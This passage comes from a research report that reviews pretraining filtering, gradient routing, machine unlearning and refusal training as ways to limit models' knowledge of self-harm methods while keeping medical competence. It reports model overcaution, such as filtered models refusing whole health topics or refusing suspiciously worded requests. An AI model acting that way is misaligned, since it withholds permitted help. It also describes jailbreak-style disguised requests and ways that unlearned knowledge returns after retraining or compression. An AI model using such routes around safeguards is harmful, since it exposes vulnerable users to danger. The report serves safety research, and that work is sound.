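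Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could offer a filtered model to the public and a complete one to trusted users. Since filtering has most of its effect early in pretraining, the developer could avoid two full training runs by training the filtered model first and then training a copy of it on the withheld text. For self-harm, the public version would still need enough toxicology to recognise an emergency and tell people to get help.

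## Experiments that confine knowledge to removable parameters

Gradient routing lets the model train on the unwanted text, unlike filtering, but confines most of what it learns there to a small set of weights, which the developer then deletes. This could help when the classifier that labels the text makes many mistakes. One training run could also produce two models, one with the knowledge and one without. The experiments so far have targeted subjects such as biology and virology, not self-harm.

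### How the training works

For every weight, the training program calculates a gradient, which shows how changing that weight would affect the loss. Ordinary training uses the gradients to adjust all the weights, but gradient routing blocks some of the adjustments, depending on what the text is about. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested a version called selective gradient masking in *Beyond Data Filtering*.

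Before training, they set aside a few weights in every layer for the unwanted subject. In their main experiment these belonged to one of the 32 attention heads, which bring in information from earlier in the text, and to 64 of the 4,096 hidden units, which process it. The program then treats text differently depending on its label:

| Text | Weights the model uses to predict it | Weights that training adjusts |
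|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | All | Only those set aside |
| Confidently labelled as harmless | All except those set aside | All except those set aside |
| Everything else | All | All |

The first rule stops the labelled text from updating the rest of the model. The second trains the rest of the model to work without the set-aside weights. After training, the developer sets those weights to zero.

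An earlier form of gradient routing blocked gradients as they travelled back through the network, which also disturbed weights that should have learned from the text. Shilov and colleagues calculate every gradient normally, then discard the ones they don't want. When they tried the earlier form on the same task, the model finished training at about the level a filtered model had reached a fifth of the way through.

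### Why mislabelled text does less damage

When a filter misses a harmful document, the whole model learns from it. Under gradient masking, training on labelled examples first makes the set-aside weights specialise in the subject. An unlabelled document on that subject then mostly changes the same weights, an effect researchers call absorption, so deleting those weights also removes most of what the model learned from the document.

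Shilov and colleagues measured absorption with children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the unwanted subject. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on the English stories and 965,000 tokens of Spanish:

leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

A filter that missed the same text would by definition have 100% leakage. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

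Spanish is an easy case because it shares few words with English. The pages that a self-harm classifier missed would look like ordinary medical pages, so the parameters that are kept might learn from them as usual. The experiment also removed labels at random, whereas a real classifier tends to miss the same kinds of page.

Absorption doesn't help with false alarms. If the classifier wrongly flags a guideline on overdose care, only the set-aside weights learn from it, and the developer deletes those weights. Absorption might even remove medical knowledge learned from pages that the classifier correctly labelled harmless. Toxicology pages resemble text about self-harm methods, so some of what the model learns from them could end up in the deleted weights.

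### Removing biology from Wikipedia

The team's more realistic experiment trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. The unwanted subject was biology, and the articles that Wikipedia's own topic classifier had labelled as biology made up 3.7% of the text. The neighbouring subjects were medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. For comparison, the team trained one model without the biology articles and another without the articles on biology or the neighbouring subjects.

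They converted each model's loss into a compute penalty:

compute penalty = 1 − (computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss / computation used in full training)

| Method | Biology | Neighbouring subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter out biology | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Filter out biology and its neighbours | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

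Removing only the biology articles made the model slightly worse at neighbouring subjects, because those articles also teach some medicine and chemistry. The stricter filter did far more harm to those subjects and removed hardly any additional biology. The filtered models gained general knowledge because the saved computation was used to train them on other articles. Shilov and colleagues give the general penalty for masking as 5% in their results but 6% in their introduction, which makes no practical difference.

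Masking removed considerably more biology knowledge than filtering out biology articles did. The biology figures are close, but a penalty of 95% corresponds to a 20-fold slowdown and one of 99% to a 100-fold slowdown. Shilov and colleagues also compared the models at earlier points in training, and at any given loss on the neighbouring subjects, masking left less biology knowledge than either filter did.

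A developer who cares most about medical competence might still prefer the biology filter, because masking's penalty on the neighbouring subjects was more than five times as large. For self-harm, where even an imperfect safeguard may be useful, the extra removal would probably not justify that penalty. However, the 38% is an average over three subjects, and the team did not report medicine separately or test the models with exam questions.

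The team then retrained the models on an equal mixture of biology and other text until they predicted biology as well as the unfiltered model. The masked model and the strictly filtered model each needed 92 million tokens of biology, while the model trained with the biology filter needed 85 million. A model treated with the unlearning method RMU needed only 13 million. The original corpus contained roughly 137 million tokens of biology, so reversing the masking took about two thirds of that amount. Some of the knowledge did return quickly. In a comparison with filtered models that were equally good at general knowledge, the masked model's biology loss at first fell faster than that of the model trained without biology articles.

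### Larger models and several subjects

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a related method, GRAM, developed by AE Studio with Anthropic. GRAM adds a small module of extra hidden units to every layer for each sensitive subject. The team used virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Training on virology always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the shared weights. On general text, the program occasionally switches on a random module so that the shared weights work well with or without one. The developer can later keep or delete each module separately, which gives 16 possible versions of the model.

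The team compared each version with an ordinary model trained on everything. A compute ratio of 0.6 means the version predicts a subject as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting modules had about the same effect as filtering, and the effect also grew with model size. The team notes that larger models were still better at the deleted subjects than smaller ones.

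Larger models also recovered less when the team retrained them on a deleted subject, but this is partly because every model relearned from the same amount of text, about half a million tokens. That was around a fifth of the smallest model's original training text on the subject and 0.2% of the largest model's. The team also trained each of the two largest sizes only once.

GRAM did better than filtering when labels were missing. The team hid half the labels when training a 400-million-parameter model, and treated unlabelled text as harmless when filtering. The compute ratio on the unwanted subjects was 0.85 with filtering and 0.60 with GRAM. The missing labels were random, as in the Spanish experiment. The team lists systematic labelling errors as an open question.

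Method knowledge might be too rare for this to work well. Each sensitive subject made up about 0.25% of the training text, 25 times the share assumed earlier for method knowledge (one page in 10,000). In a test on children's stories, the team kept the total amount of text fixed and raised the number of removable topics from four to 20. The compute ratio on deleted topics rose from about 0.65 to 0.74, which the team attributed to having less text from which to isolate each topic.

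### Moving knowledge within a finished model

Both methods must be in place when pretraining begins. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to existing models in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*. Their method, REX, works on models whose layers contain many small networks called experts, with a router that chooses a few of them for each token.

REX first finds the experts that the model uses more for hazardous text than for general text. It copies eight of these in each layer and weakens the originals. In further training, hazardous text updates only the copies, and the model processes general text without them. This training also teaches the router to send hazardous text to the copies. The developer then deletes the copies and uses a light round of RMU to remove any remaining hazardous knowledge.

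That last step caused much of the drop in scores. Three models that had scored between 79% and 83% on weapons-related biology still scored between 63% and 70% after the team deleted the copied experts, so the original experts had kept much of the knowledge. After RMU, the scores fell to between 30% and 34%.

Jin and colleagues also reported what happened to biology and health, which few of these experiments do. This table compares REX with the same round of RMU alone on Intern-S2, a model from Shanghai AI Laboratory:

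| Measure | RMU alone | REX |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons-related biology | 33.3% | 29.6% |
| The same test after further training on unrelated text | 81.0% | 55.0% |
| Ten biology and health subjects in MMLU | 85.8% | 68.2% |
| All other MMLU subjects | 84.2% | 83.2% |

REX removed the knowledge more durably, but the model scored nearly 18 points lower on biology and health. Its score on the other subjects fell by only one point, so testing those alone would have missed the damage. On a second model, Gemma 4, a separately tuned version of RMU removed about as much weapons-related biology as REX and left almost the same score on the ten subjects (60.4%, against 59.8% for REX). The damage may therefore come from removing the knowledge thoroughly, regardless of the technique. If so, moving knowledge of self-harm methods into separate weights would not by itself protect knowledge of toxicology.

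### One model for clinicians and another for the public

All three methods can produce a public model without the removable weights and a full model for people whose work requires the knowledge. With GRAM, a company could run both from a single copy, switching modules on for some users and off for others. A hospital pharmacist could ask the full model for a toxicity threshold that, if the separation worked, was never stored in the shared weights.

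The full model may be worse than an ordinary one. In Shilov and colleagues' main experiment, it had a penalty of 85% on biology before any deletion, because so few of its weights could learn from the labelled articles. A clinicians' model built this way would be poor at the subject it was meant to cover. When the team set aside more weights and let biology articles change some of the shared ones, the penalty was 30% before deletion and 88% after it. These settings made the full model much better at biology, but they also left more biology in the public model than the main experiment did.

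GRAM has a similar trade-off. On the children's stories, letting text on a removable topic always change the shared weights, rather than never, raised the compute ratio from 0.88 to 1.04 on the kept topics, but also from 0.69 to 0.89 on the deleted ones. REX gave better full models. After further training, they scored between 2 and 6 points below the original models on the hazardous subjects.

As far as developers have disclosed, none of these methods is in routine use. Anthropic has not applied GRAM to any Claude model and is not sure it ever will, according to its *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*. It also warns that some knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. The GRAM experiments did not include the training that turns a base model into an assistant, and that training could weaken the separation.

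A company would also have to decide who counts as a clinician. It could check doctors, nurses and pharmacists against professional registers, but would need to do so in every country where it offers the full model. Care-home staff and crisis-line volunteers may need some of the same information without appearing on any register. Having hospitals vouch for their own staff would be simpler but would leave out people who work alone or for small charities. Verification also would not show whether a doctor or nurse was in crisis, so those who were would still have access to the full model, as would anyone who borrowed their account.

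Patients and carers would get the reduced version. A parent whose child has swallowed something would lose little if the model could still recognise the emergency. Someone who takes several medicines and wants to know whether a new one is dangerous with them would lose more, as would someone who looks after a relative at home and can't reach a pharmacist until Monday. If removing method knowledge damaged related medical knowledge as much as REX damaged knowledge of biology and health, these people would also get worse answers to questions unrelated to self-harm.

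People might not notice that a model has lost a subject, because it can stay fluent, as Rathi and Radford's filtered models did. When the GRAM team deleted the module for stories about aliens and asked the model to continue a story about a strange noise outside a boy's house, it wrote about tiny robots working in the fields. A reader who hadn't seen the original would have no reason to think anything was missing.

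## Unlearning experiments and their effect on medical knowledge

Unlearning starts from a finished model, so a developer could apply it to one that people already use and repeat it when testers find more knowledge to remove. The main experiments target weapons-related biology, cybersecurity and patient records, but none targets knowledge of self-harm methods.

### Raising the loss on unwanted text

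The simplest approach, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training to make the model worse at predicting the forget set. It has no natural stopping point because the loss on a token rises without limit as the model's probability for it approaches zero. Training can therefore keep changing the weights long after the model has stopped giving the right answer, and those changes damage other abilities.

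Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, applied gradient ascent to Llama 3.1 8B. The model's accuracy fell from 76% to 26% on weapons-related biology and from 60% to 24% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Both final scores are about what guessing would give.

Researchers limit this damage in several ways. Gradient difference adds a term that rewards good predictions on the retain set. A variant called KL minimisation keeps the model's predictions on that set close to the original model's. Preference methods such as SimNPO treat the unwanted answers as if a human rater had rejected them. Even so, Barez and colleagues warn that damage builds up when a developer unlearns in rounds, because each round starts from a model that the last one damaged. Removing self-harm methods would probably take several rounds, since nobody has a complete list of the facts to remove.

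### Scrambling internal representations

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes what happens inside the model. As a model reads, each layer turns every token into a list of numbers, its representation of that token in context, and later layers use these numbers to predict what comes next. RMU trains the model to give all unwanted text the same meaningless representation. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) sets out the quantity that training minimises, which in slightly simplified notation is:

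L(θ) = E_F[ (1/n) Σₜ ‖h_θ(t) − c·u‖² ] + α · E_R[ (1/n) Σₜ ‖h_θ(t) − h₀(t)‖² ]

- θ is the model's weights, some of which training adjusts.
- h_θ(t) is the representation of token t at one chosen layer.
- h₀(t) is the representation of the same token in a frozen copy of the original model.
- u is a random direction of length 1, which stays fixed, and c sets how far along it the target lies.
- n is the number of tokens in a text, and Σₜ adds up the results for all of them.
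- E_F and E_R are averages over the texts in the forget set and the retain set.
- ‖·‖² is the squared distance between two representations.
- α sets how much the retain set counts.

Suppose each representation has only two numbers, with u = (0.8, 0.6) and c = 5, so the target is (4, 3). A forget-set token at (1, −1) contributes 3² + 4² = 25 to the loss, and training pushes it towards (4, 3) regardless of the token's meaning. A retain-set token that drifts from (2, 1) to (2.5, 1) contributes 0.25α. If α is 100, that drift adds 25 to the loss, as much as leaving the forget-set token where it was.

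Unlike gradient ascent, RMU has a fixed target, so training can finish. But the target is crude. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) describes RMU as collapsing the forget set's representations to a single point, and proposes removing only the information those representations carry about the next token. *An Adversarial Perspective* describes RMU as highly sensitive to keywords. Once an RMU-treated model detects a hazardous concept, it also distorts its representations of all later tokens in the prompt.

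This could be a serious problem in medicine. If a developer used RMU to remove knowledge of self-harm methods, a nurse's mention of an overdose in the first line of a question might trigger the distortion, and the model would then misread the patient's symptoms in the second line.

### The 2024 results on weapons knowledge

Much of this research started with Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*. They published 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, written to test knowledge close to the most dangerous material without revealing it. Later researchers cite the paper as the source of RMU. One version of it reports results for a close relative called CUT, which pushes representations of hazardous text in the direction that separates a prompt addressed to a novice from one addressed to an expert:

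| Model | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, after CUT | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| Yi-34B, original | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% |
| Yi-34B, after CUT | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% |

These models are now very old, but the results were a large improvement at the time. The best of three earlier methods lowered Zephyr's biosecurity score only to 45.2% and removed more of its general knowledge.

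The overall MMLU score dropped only slightly, but losses were larger in subjects close to the knowledge being removed. Scores in college biology and college computer science changed little. Scores in virology and computer security fell steeply, and Li and colleagues concluded that CUT had removed introductory knowledge of these two subjects. Jin and colleagues tested RMU on two newer models and found that the damage varies a good deal with the model and the settings.

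The choice of retain set probably contributed. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology and cybersecurity text for this purpose, but CUT worked better when they used general Wikipedia articles instead. They thought the model relearned the unwanted knowledge from text too similar to the forget set. This problem would be harder for a developer removing self-harm methods, because the retain set would have to include toxicology and emergency medicine, the subjects most likely to restore what the developer is trying to remove.

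Li and colleagues did not try to make models unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure whether the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability. The same doubt applies to pharmacology, and the loss would matter more in a medical model.

They held back 122 biosecurity questions as too sensitive to publish, and their models scored about the same on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This comparison would transfer well to self-harm, where clinicians could write a private test of method knowledge and check whether models score about the same on a safer public test.

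### Knowledge that returns after retraining

Li and colleagues also looked for hidden knowledge by training a simple classifier to predict the answers from the model's internal activity. The classifier did little better than chance, which they took as a sign that CUT had done more than hide the knowledge. Deeb and Roger point out that such classifiers also fail on models treated with RMU, even though other techniques can recover the knowledge.

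Their own test retrains an unlearned model on some of the removed facts and then asks about others. They tried it on RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers, mostly with Llama 3 8B. They considered only cases where unlearning had cost at most 5% of the accuracy on the retain set, and measured:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

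For facts the model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three methods. This rate slightly overstates how much knowledge came back, because a model that knew nothing would get a quarter of the questions right by guessing. If the original model scored 70%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%. The unlearned model would have regained 37 of the 45 points above chance, or roughly 80%.

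On a test about the years of historical events, Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retain set dropped to 25%, but retraining still brought back much of the unlearned knowledge. A developer who responded to a failed test by strengthening the unlearning could therefore destroy a model's medical competence and still leave knowledge of self-harm methods in its weights.

The results were different for invented birthdays, which the model had learned in a short round of extra training. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%. The model's accuracy must therefore have been below 35% too, close to the 31% scored by a model that had never seen those birthdays. The recovery rate after RMU was still high. Deeb and Roger suspect that late training makes shallow changes that are easy to undo, and warn that experiments on such facts can make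 unlearning look more thorough than it is. Models learn about self-harm methods mainly in pretraining, so the less encouraging results are the relevant ones.

As with filtering, it matters less for self-harm than for weapons that retraining can easily restore the knowledge. But a hospital that fine-tunes a public model on its own records could accidentally bring back knowledge that unlearning had hidden.

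### Knowledge that returns after compression

Compressing a model can also undo unlearning. Developers routinely compress models so they can run on cheaper hardware. Storing each weight in 4 bits, for example, leaves only 16 possible values, so compression rounds each weight to the nearest one. If unlearning changed a weight only slightly, the old and new versions may round to the same value, which erases the change.

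Sadhu and colleagues estimate that in Llama 3.1 8B the gap between neighbouring values is about 0.00084. Gradient ascent applied to the whole model can change a typical weight by only about 0.000002, roughly 380 times smaller than that gap, before performance on the retain set drops too much.

Compression had a modest measured effect. After gradient ascent, it raised the model's score on weapons-related biology from 26% to 31%, recovering about a tenth of the 50 points lost to unlearning, and the model was already useless for other purposes. Across two models and three hazardous subjects, compression changed the score after gradient ascent by between −2.0 and +5.7 points. The largest rise for any unlearning method was 13 points, for SimNPO on cybersecurity. Sadhu and colleagues describe the return of knowledge as systematic, but in several of their own tests compression made no difference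 or lowered the score. They did not test RMU. They cite an earlier study by Zhang and colleagues (2025) that reported recovery of up to 83%.

One proposed method changes only about 3% of the weights and enlarges each change until it survives rounding. The forgetting survived compression, with scores on weapons-related biology of 43% before and 39% after, and MMLU fell by only 3 points. But accuracy on the benchmark's retain split, which covers closely related knowledge that the method should have preserved, fell from 76% to 52%.

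For self-harm, even a small effect is worth checking because it can occur without anyone attacking the model. Someone who downloads a compressed copy to run on a laptop may be using a version that its developer never tested. The developer could run the same tests of method knowledge and medical competence on every compressed version it releases.

### Forgetting patients who share a disease

The most direct medical evidence comes from *AMNESIA* (Davoudi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026), which studied unlearning for privacy. A patient may ask a hospital to delete their record, and a model trained on that record should then forget it. The team took 8,820 anonymised patient notes from published case reports, sorted them into 11 disease categories, and used a language model to write eight questions about each note, or 70,560 in total. They trained Llama 3 8B on the notes and most of the questions,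 then used four unlearning methods to remove what it had learned about 5% to 25% of the patients.

When the patients to be forgotten were chosen at random, RMU and SimNPO barely removed any information about them. KL minimisation made the model forget them, but mostly by making it repeat the same token, so it could no longer answer questions about the other patients either.

The results changed when all the forgotten patients had the same type of disease. Davoudi and colleagues scored answers about the retained patients from 0 to 1, mainly by how closely they matched the correct answers. As the number of forgotten cancer patients grew, RMU and SimNPO made the model forget them more thoroughly, but the score for the remaining cancer patients fell from about 0.83 to 0.37. The score for patients with other diseases stayed at 0.90 or above. When the forgotten patients had infectious and immune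 diseases, the score for the remaining patients with those diseases fell from 0.87 to 0.62 under RMU and from 0.84 to 0.53 under SimNPO.

The largest cancer experiment removed 2,205 of the 2,669 cancer patients (83%), leaving only 464. The largest experiment on infectious and immune diseases removed 90% of those patients but did less damage, so the share removed can't fully explain the damage. The smallest experiments removed 441 patients, about a sixth of the cancer group, and did much less harm.

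Davoudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning eroded the medical knowledge shared by these patients' notes. Their test can't confirm this, because they wrote the questions so that general medical knowledge would not be enough to answer them. A model could fail every question about a particular patient's tumour and still correctly describe how doctors treat that kind of tumour. RMU might also have trained the model to scramble anything that looked like a cancer note, which would lower the same scores without erasing any general knowledge. The model had also learned the notes late in training, and Deeb and Roger found that unlearning can look unusually thorough for information learned then.

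The pattern is still a warning for anyone unlearning self-harm methods. The forget set would be almost entirely about injury and poisoning, and so would much of the medical text the model most needs to keep. If unlearning removes knowledge by subject, as it seems to have done here, the model would lose far more of its knowledge of poisoning guidelines than of cardiology.

### Keeping medicine and forgetting everything else

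Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, reversed the usual approach. Nobody can list every harmful thing a model might produce, so they list what it should keep and make it forget the rest. The model generates varied text of its own, and training makes its predictions on that text more uniform, so that every possible next token becomes about equally likely. At the same time, ordinary training on 52,000 medical instructions preserves medicine:

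training loss = λ × (average log-probability of the model's own text) + (1 − λ) × (loss on medical text)

The developer sets λ, which was 0.6 in most of the experiments. When the finished model's predictions for a request are close to uniform, the system sends a fixed refusal instead of the nonsense the model would otherwise produce.

The table shows results for the largest of the four models, OLMo 2 7B. The last two columns give the share of harmful requests that succeeded when asked plainly and when disguised to get past safeguards, respectively.

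| Version of the model | Medical exams | Harmful requests | Disguised requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.6% | 0.0% | 29.2% |
| Trained further on medicine only | 48.0% | 6.0% | 45.9% |
| Trained on safety preferences and medicine | 48.8% | 1.0% | 28.6% |
| Unlearning of 40,000 harmful examples | 46.3% | 0.0% | 42.1% |
| Exclusive Unlearning | 47.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Exclusive Unlearning blocked almost all the disguised requests and lowered the exam score by 3 points, about as much as medical training alone did. On 1,000 real questions from patients, another language model rated the answers as accurate as the original model's but less useful (2.65 out of 5, compared with 3.08). Medical training alone had the same effect on usefulness.

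The model became much worse at other subjects. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 71% to 0.4%, and its MMLU score fell from 44% to 23%, which is about chance. Clinical tools often have to do arithmetic, so a hospital would need to add mathematics to the subjects to keep. Sasaki and colleagues recommend the method only for specialised models.

The method also does little about harmful knowledge that is part of medicine. Sasaki and colleagues found that the model had forgotten harmful requests because it represented them very differently from medical ones. General requests that resembled medical ones, such as those about health and care, often survived even though nobody had listed them to be kept. A question about a self-harm method would probably survive for the same reason if it were worded like a toxicology question. Leaving dangerous facts out of the medical training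 text would not reliably remove them from the model, because the method keeps whatever is similar to that text. The success rates cover harmful requests in general, and the main experiments did not test harmful medical questions separately.

The method might even fail in the opposite direction, by leaving someone in crisis with only a statement that the model can't answer. If they write about despair in everyday language, with no medical terms, their message could fall outside the retained subject. The patient questions that Sasaki and colleagues used don't show whether this happens, since they came from a medical advice service. A developer would need to add conversations about distress to the retain set and test them separately.

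When the team trained one of these models on just 400 examples from a general instruction set, the success rate of harmful requests rose to about 40%. They concluded that the method suppresses harmful abilities but does not fully erase them, and advised against training a model further after using it.

### Protecting the nearest harmless knowledge

Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, tried to protect the knowledge closest to the target. The method starts from pairs of requests that use similar language, one hazardous and one harmless, such as exploiting a software flaw and checking that a repair works. It records the model's internal activity on the harmless requests and finds the main directions in which that activity varies. Unlearning may then change the model only in ways that leave those directions alone:

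W′ = W + ΔW (I − VVᵀ)

W is a table of weights in one layer, W′ is the same table after unlearning, and ΔW is the change that unlearning would make without this protection. The columns of V are the protected directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns swapped, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves any input unchanged. If an input lies entirely along the protected directions, the bracket turns it into zero and the layer treats it exactly as before. In the main tests, V covered 95% of the activity on harmless requests but used only about 8% of the dimensions in the layers that Ronchetti changed, which left most dimensions free for unlearning.

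Ronchetti tested the method on cybersecurity with four small models. The version that trains gradually gave these results, before and after unlearning:

| Model | Hazardous knowledge questions | MMLU | Hazardous requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 49.3% → 48.0% | 73.9% → 72.9% | 22.5% → 3.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 41.1% → 40.6% | 57.1% → 56.3% | 30.6% → 23.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.7% → 42.1% | 58.0% → 58.2% | 98.8% → 99.6% |
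| Granite-4.2-3B | 38.4% → 28.1% | 52.4% → 32.3% | 78.0% → 66.9% |

Three of the models kept almost all the hazardous knowledge. Two of them refused more often, probably because they already tended to refuse such requests and unlearning made answering less likely. The third, SmolLM, had hardly ever refused before unlearning and still didn't afterwards. Only Granite lost much of the knowledge, and its general ability also fell by 20 points. Ronchetti acknowledges that the method mainly steers models towards refusing, and that someone who already has a few candidate answers could still use the model to pick the right one.

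The models answered at least 99.6% of the matching harmless requests, but this figure measures only whether a model replied, so a wrong reply counts as a success. A medical version of the test would need clinicians to check the answers.

The evidence on relearning is also limited. Qwen did not regain its hazardous knowledge in 100 steps of further training, but unlearning had lowered its accuracy by only about one percentage point, or roughly two dozen of 1,987 questions. Ronchetti did not compare the method with RMU or test it on a medical subject.

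Pairing dangerous requests with harmless ones would suit self-harm topics where the two need different knowledge. A developer could pair a request for a harmful procedure with a question about treating the injury, and try to remove only the procedure. But where both requests depend on the same toxicity threshold, preserving the knowledge needed to answer a clinician also preserves the threshold.

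## Refusal training and whether a model must know what it declines

When a dangerous number is also a toxicity threshold that clinicians use, filtering and unlearning can't remove one and keep the other. Refusal training leaves the number in the model's weights and is meant to control when the model outputs it.

### How a model learns to decline

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) followed a common approach, combining 20,000 ordinary requests and helpful answers with 1,000 harmful requests and refusals written by GPT-4o. Training raises the probability of each token in an example reply, given the request and the preceding tokens of the reply. After this training, two models with 7 billion and 8 billion parameters gave safe replies to more than 90% of harmful test prompts. A few examples have a broad effect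 because learning to refuse one request makes a model more likely to refuse similar ones. The opening of a reply matters most because a reply that begins with an apology tends to continue as a refusal.

Preference training, which rewards replies that people or a second model rate highly, can then teach a model to refuse kindly rather than curtly. This is particularly important for self-harm, where clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, found more empathy in refusals about suicide and self-harm than in any other category, but about 40% of them still took a negative stance towards the request.

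People can sometimes get around a refusal, because the knowledge is still in the weights.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

A model that decides from the request alone can be misled by its wording. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 two requests for the same technical details about setting off pyrotechnics. It answered the one in neutral engineering language and refused the one that sounded suspicious, although answering either would have been equally dangerous.

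Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, trains the model to make its answer safe. The model first reads a written safety policy, reasons about it and replies. The developers then train it on that reasoning and reply without showing it the policy, so that it learns to apply the policy from memory. It can answer in full, give general information without operational detail, or decline and suggest something else. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, each reply earns:

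reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. If someone asks for a dangerous detail, a full answer might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, giving a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, giving a reward of 0.1. A reply that withholds the detail but helps with the problem behind the request might score 0.7 and 1, giving a reward of 0.7. A reward based only on whether the model refused would not encourage the third kind of reply.

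Yuan and colleagues compared a model trained to refuse with a new version that differed only in its safety training. Outside reviewers read both versions' replies to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the new version's replies safe, compared with 87% of the other's, and found the new version more helpful in 53% of pairs and less helpful in 30%. They also rated a third fewer of its replies clearly unsafe. However, an automated grader found that the new version gave slightly more unsafe replies to malicious requests about illicit behaviour, though these were probably less severe.

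The published results cover illicit behaviour, sexual content, hate and sensitive personal information, but not self-harm. Under OpenAI's policy on wrongdoing, the model should disengage politely when someone states a clear intention to cause harm. That rule would be wrong for self-harm, because a person who states an intention to harm themselves needs the model to keep talking to them. The reward suits self-harm better than this rule does, because it can count support as helpful even when the model withholds the information.

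### The same question from three people

Suppose someone asks how much of a certain medicine is dangerous. For a nurse treating an overdose, the best answer gives the treatment threshold, its source and the next clinical steps. A parent whose child may have swallowed the medicine should contact a poison or emergency service immediately, and needs to know what information to have ready. A person in crisis needs a reply that acknowledges their distress, asks whether they have taken anything and whether they are safe, and helps them reach someone. Telling that person the dangerous dose could put them at risk.

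The model can judge who is asking only from the conversation, any instructions from the company running the service, and perhaps some account details. These may contain clues, such as clinical vocabulary, a mention of a child or an earlier message about despair, but the model can't verify them. Someone in crisis may falsely claim to be a nurse or may actually be one, and a parent in a hurry may write as tersely as a doctor. Training can make a model better at using such clues, but it can't help when there are none.

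The model doesn't always need to resolve this uncertainty before it replies. The parent and a person who has already taken something both need urgent help, so the model can begin with that advice and then ask what has happened. Withholding the threshold does little harm to the parent and more to the nurse, though a hospital's own tool could look it up. If a public chatbot gave the threshold to everyone who claimed to be a nurse, anyone could get it by making that claim.

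### The case for learning about harm

To respond differently to these people, a model has to recognise danger. People at risk may speak in hints, jokes or slang, and a model that was not trained on such language may miss what they mean. A model with no knowledge of poisoning may reassure someone who needs an ambulance. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models learned to refuse health questions, but refusing an entire subject is easier than noticing a risk in an ordinary sentence.

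An early experiment supports part of this argument. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on different selections of text. For some models, they filtered out documents that an automated classifier had scored as profane, insulting or threatening. These models produced less toxic language but were worse at recognising it. The strictest filter removed 39% of the text and lowered question-answering scores by 2.7% on average. A milder filter removed 24% and lowered biomedical scores by 3.3%.

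Longpre and colleagues note that the lower question-answering scores may be due simply to less training text. But when they removed 54% of the text for low quality, average scores rose slightly, so quantity alone probably doesn't explain the loss. The filters targeted offensive language, so we can't tell from the experiment what would happen if a developer removed calm descriptions of self-harm methods.

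Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, asked whether toxic text could make a model easier to correct later. They trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text and added posts from an abusive forum, which made up between 0% and 25% of the total. They then tried several ways of reducing toxicity, including preference training and steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from a chosen concept while it writes. The table shows toxicity scores on one test, from 0 to 100, where lower is better:

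| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | 10% forum posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Training on the forum posts made the untreated model more toxic but made the treated ones much less toxic. Li and colleagues think that a model that sees more examples of toxicity represents it more separately from other concepts, so developers can suppress it with less damage to everything else. A small artificial model showed this pattern, and simple classifiers detected toxicity slightly more accurately from the internal activity of the model trained on forum posts.

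The table overstates the advantage of strong steering, which damaged general language prediction more in the model trained on forum posts than in the clean model. Medium steering of the forum-trained model did about as much damage as strong steering of the clean model. At those settings, the forum-trained model was much less toxic on this test (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on a second test (14.3 against 13.3).

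*Safety Pretraining* comes closer to refusal because it measured how often models complied with harmful requests. Its models had 1.7 billion parameters and received the same refusal training after pretraining. The team then trained them further on school mathematics, since even harmless training can weaken refusals, and tested them again:

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
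| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only the safest documents | 43.8% |
| Safest documents and rewritten unsafe ones | 33.6% |
| The same, with example refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, with warning tags | 8.4% |

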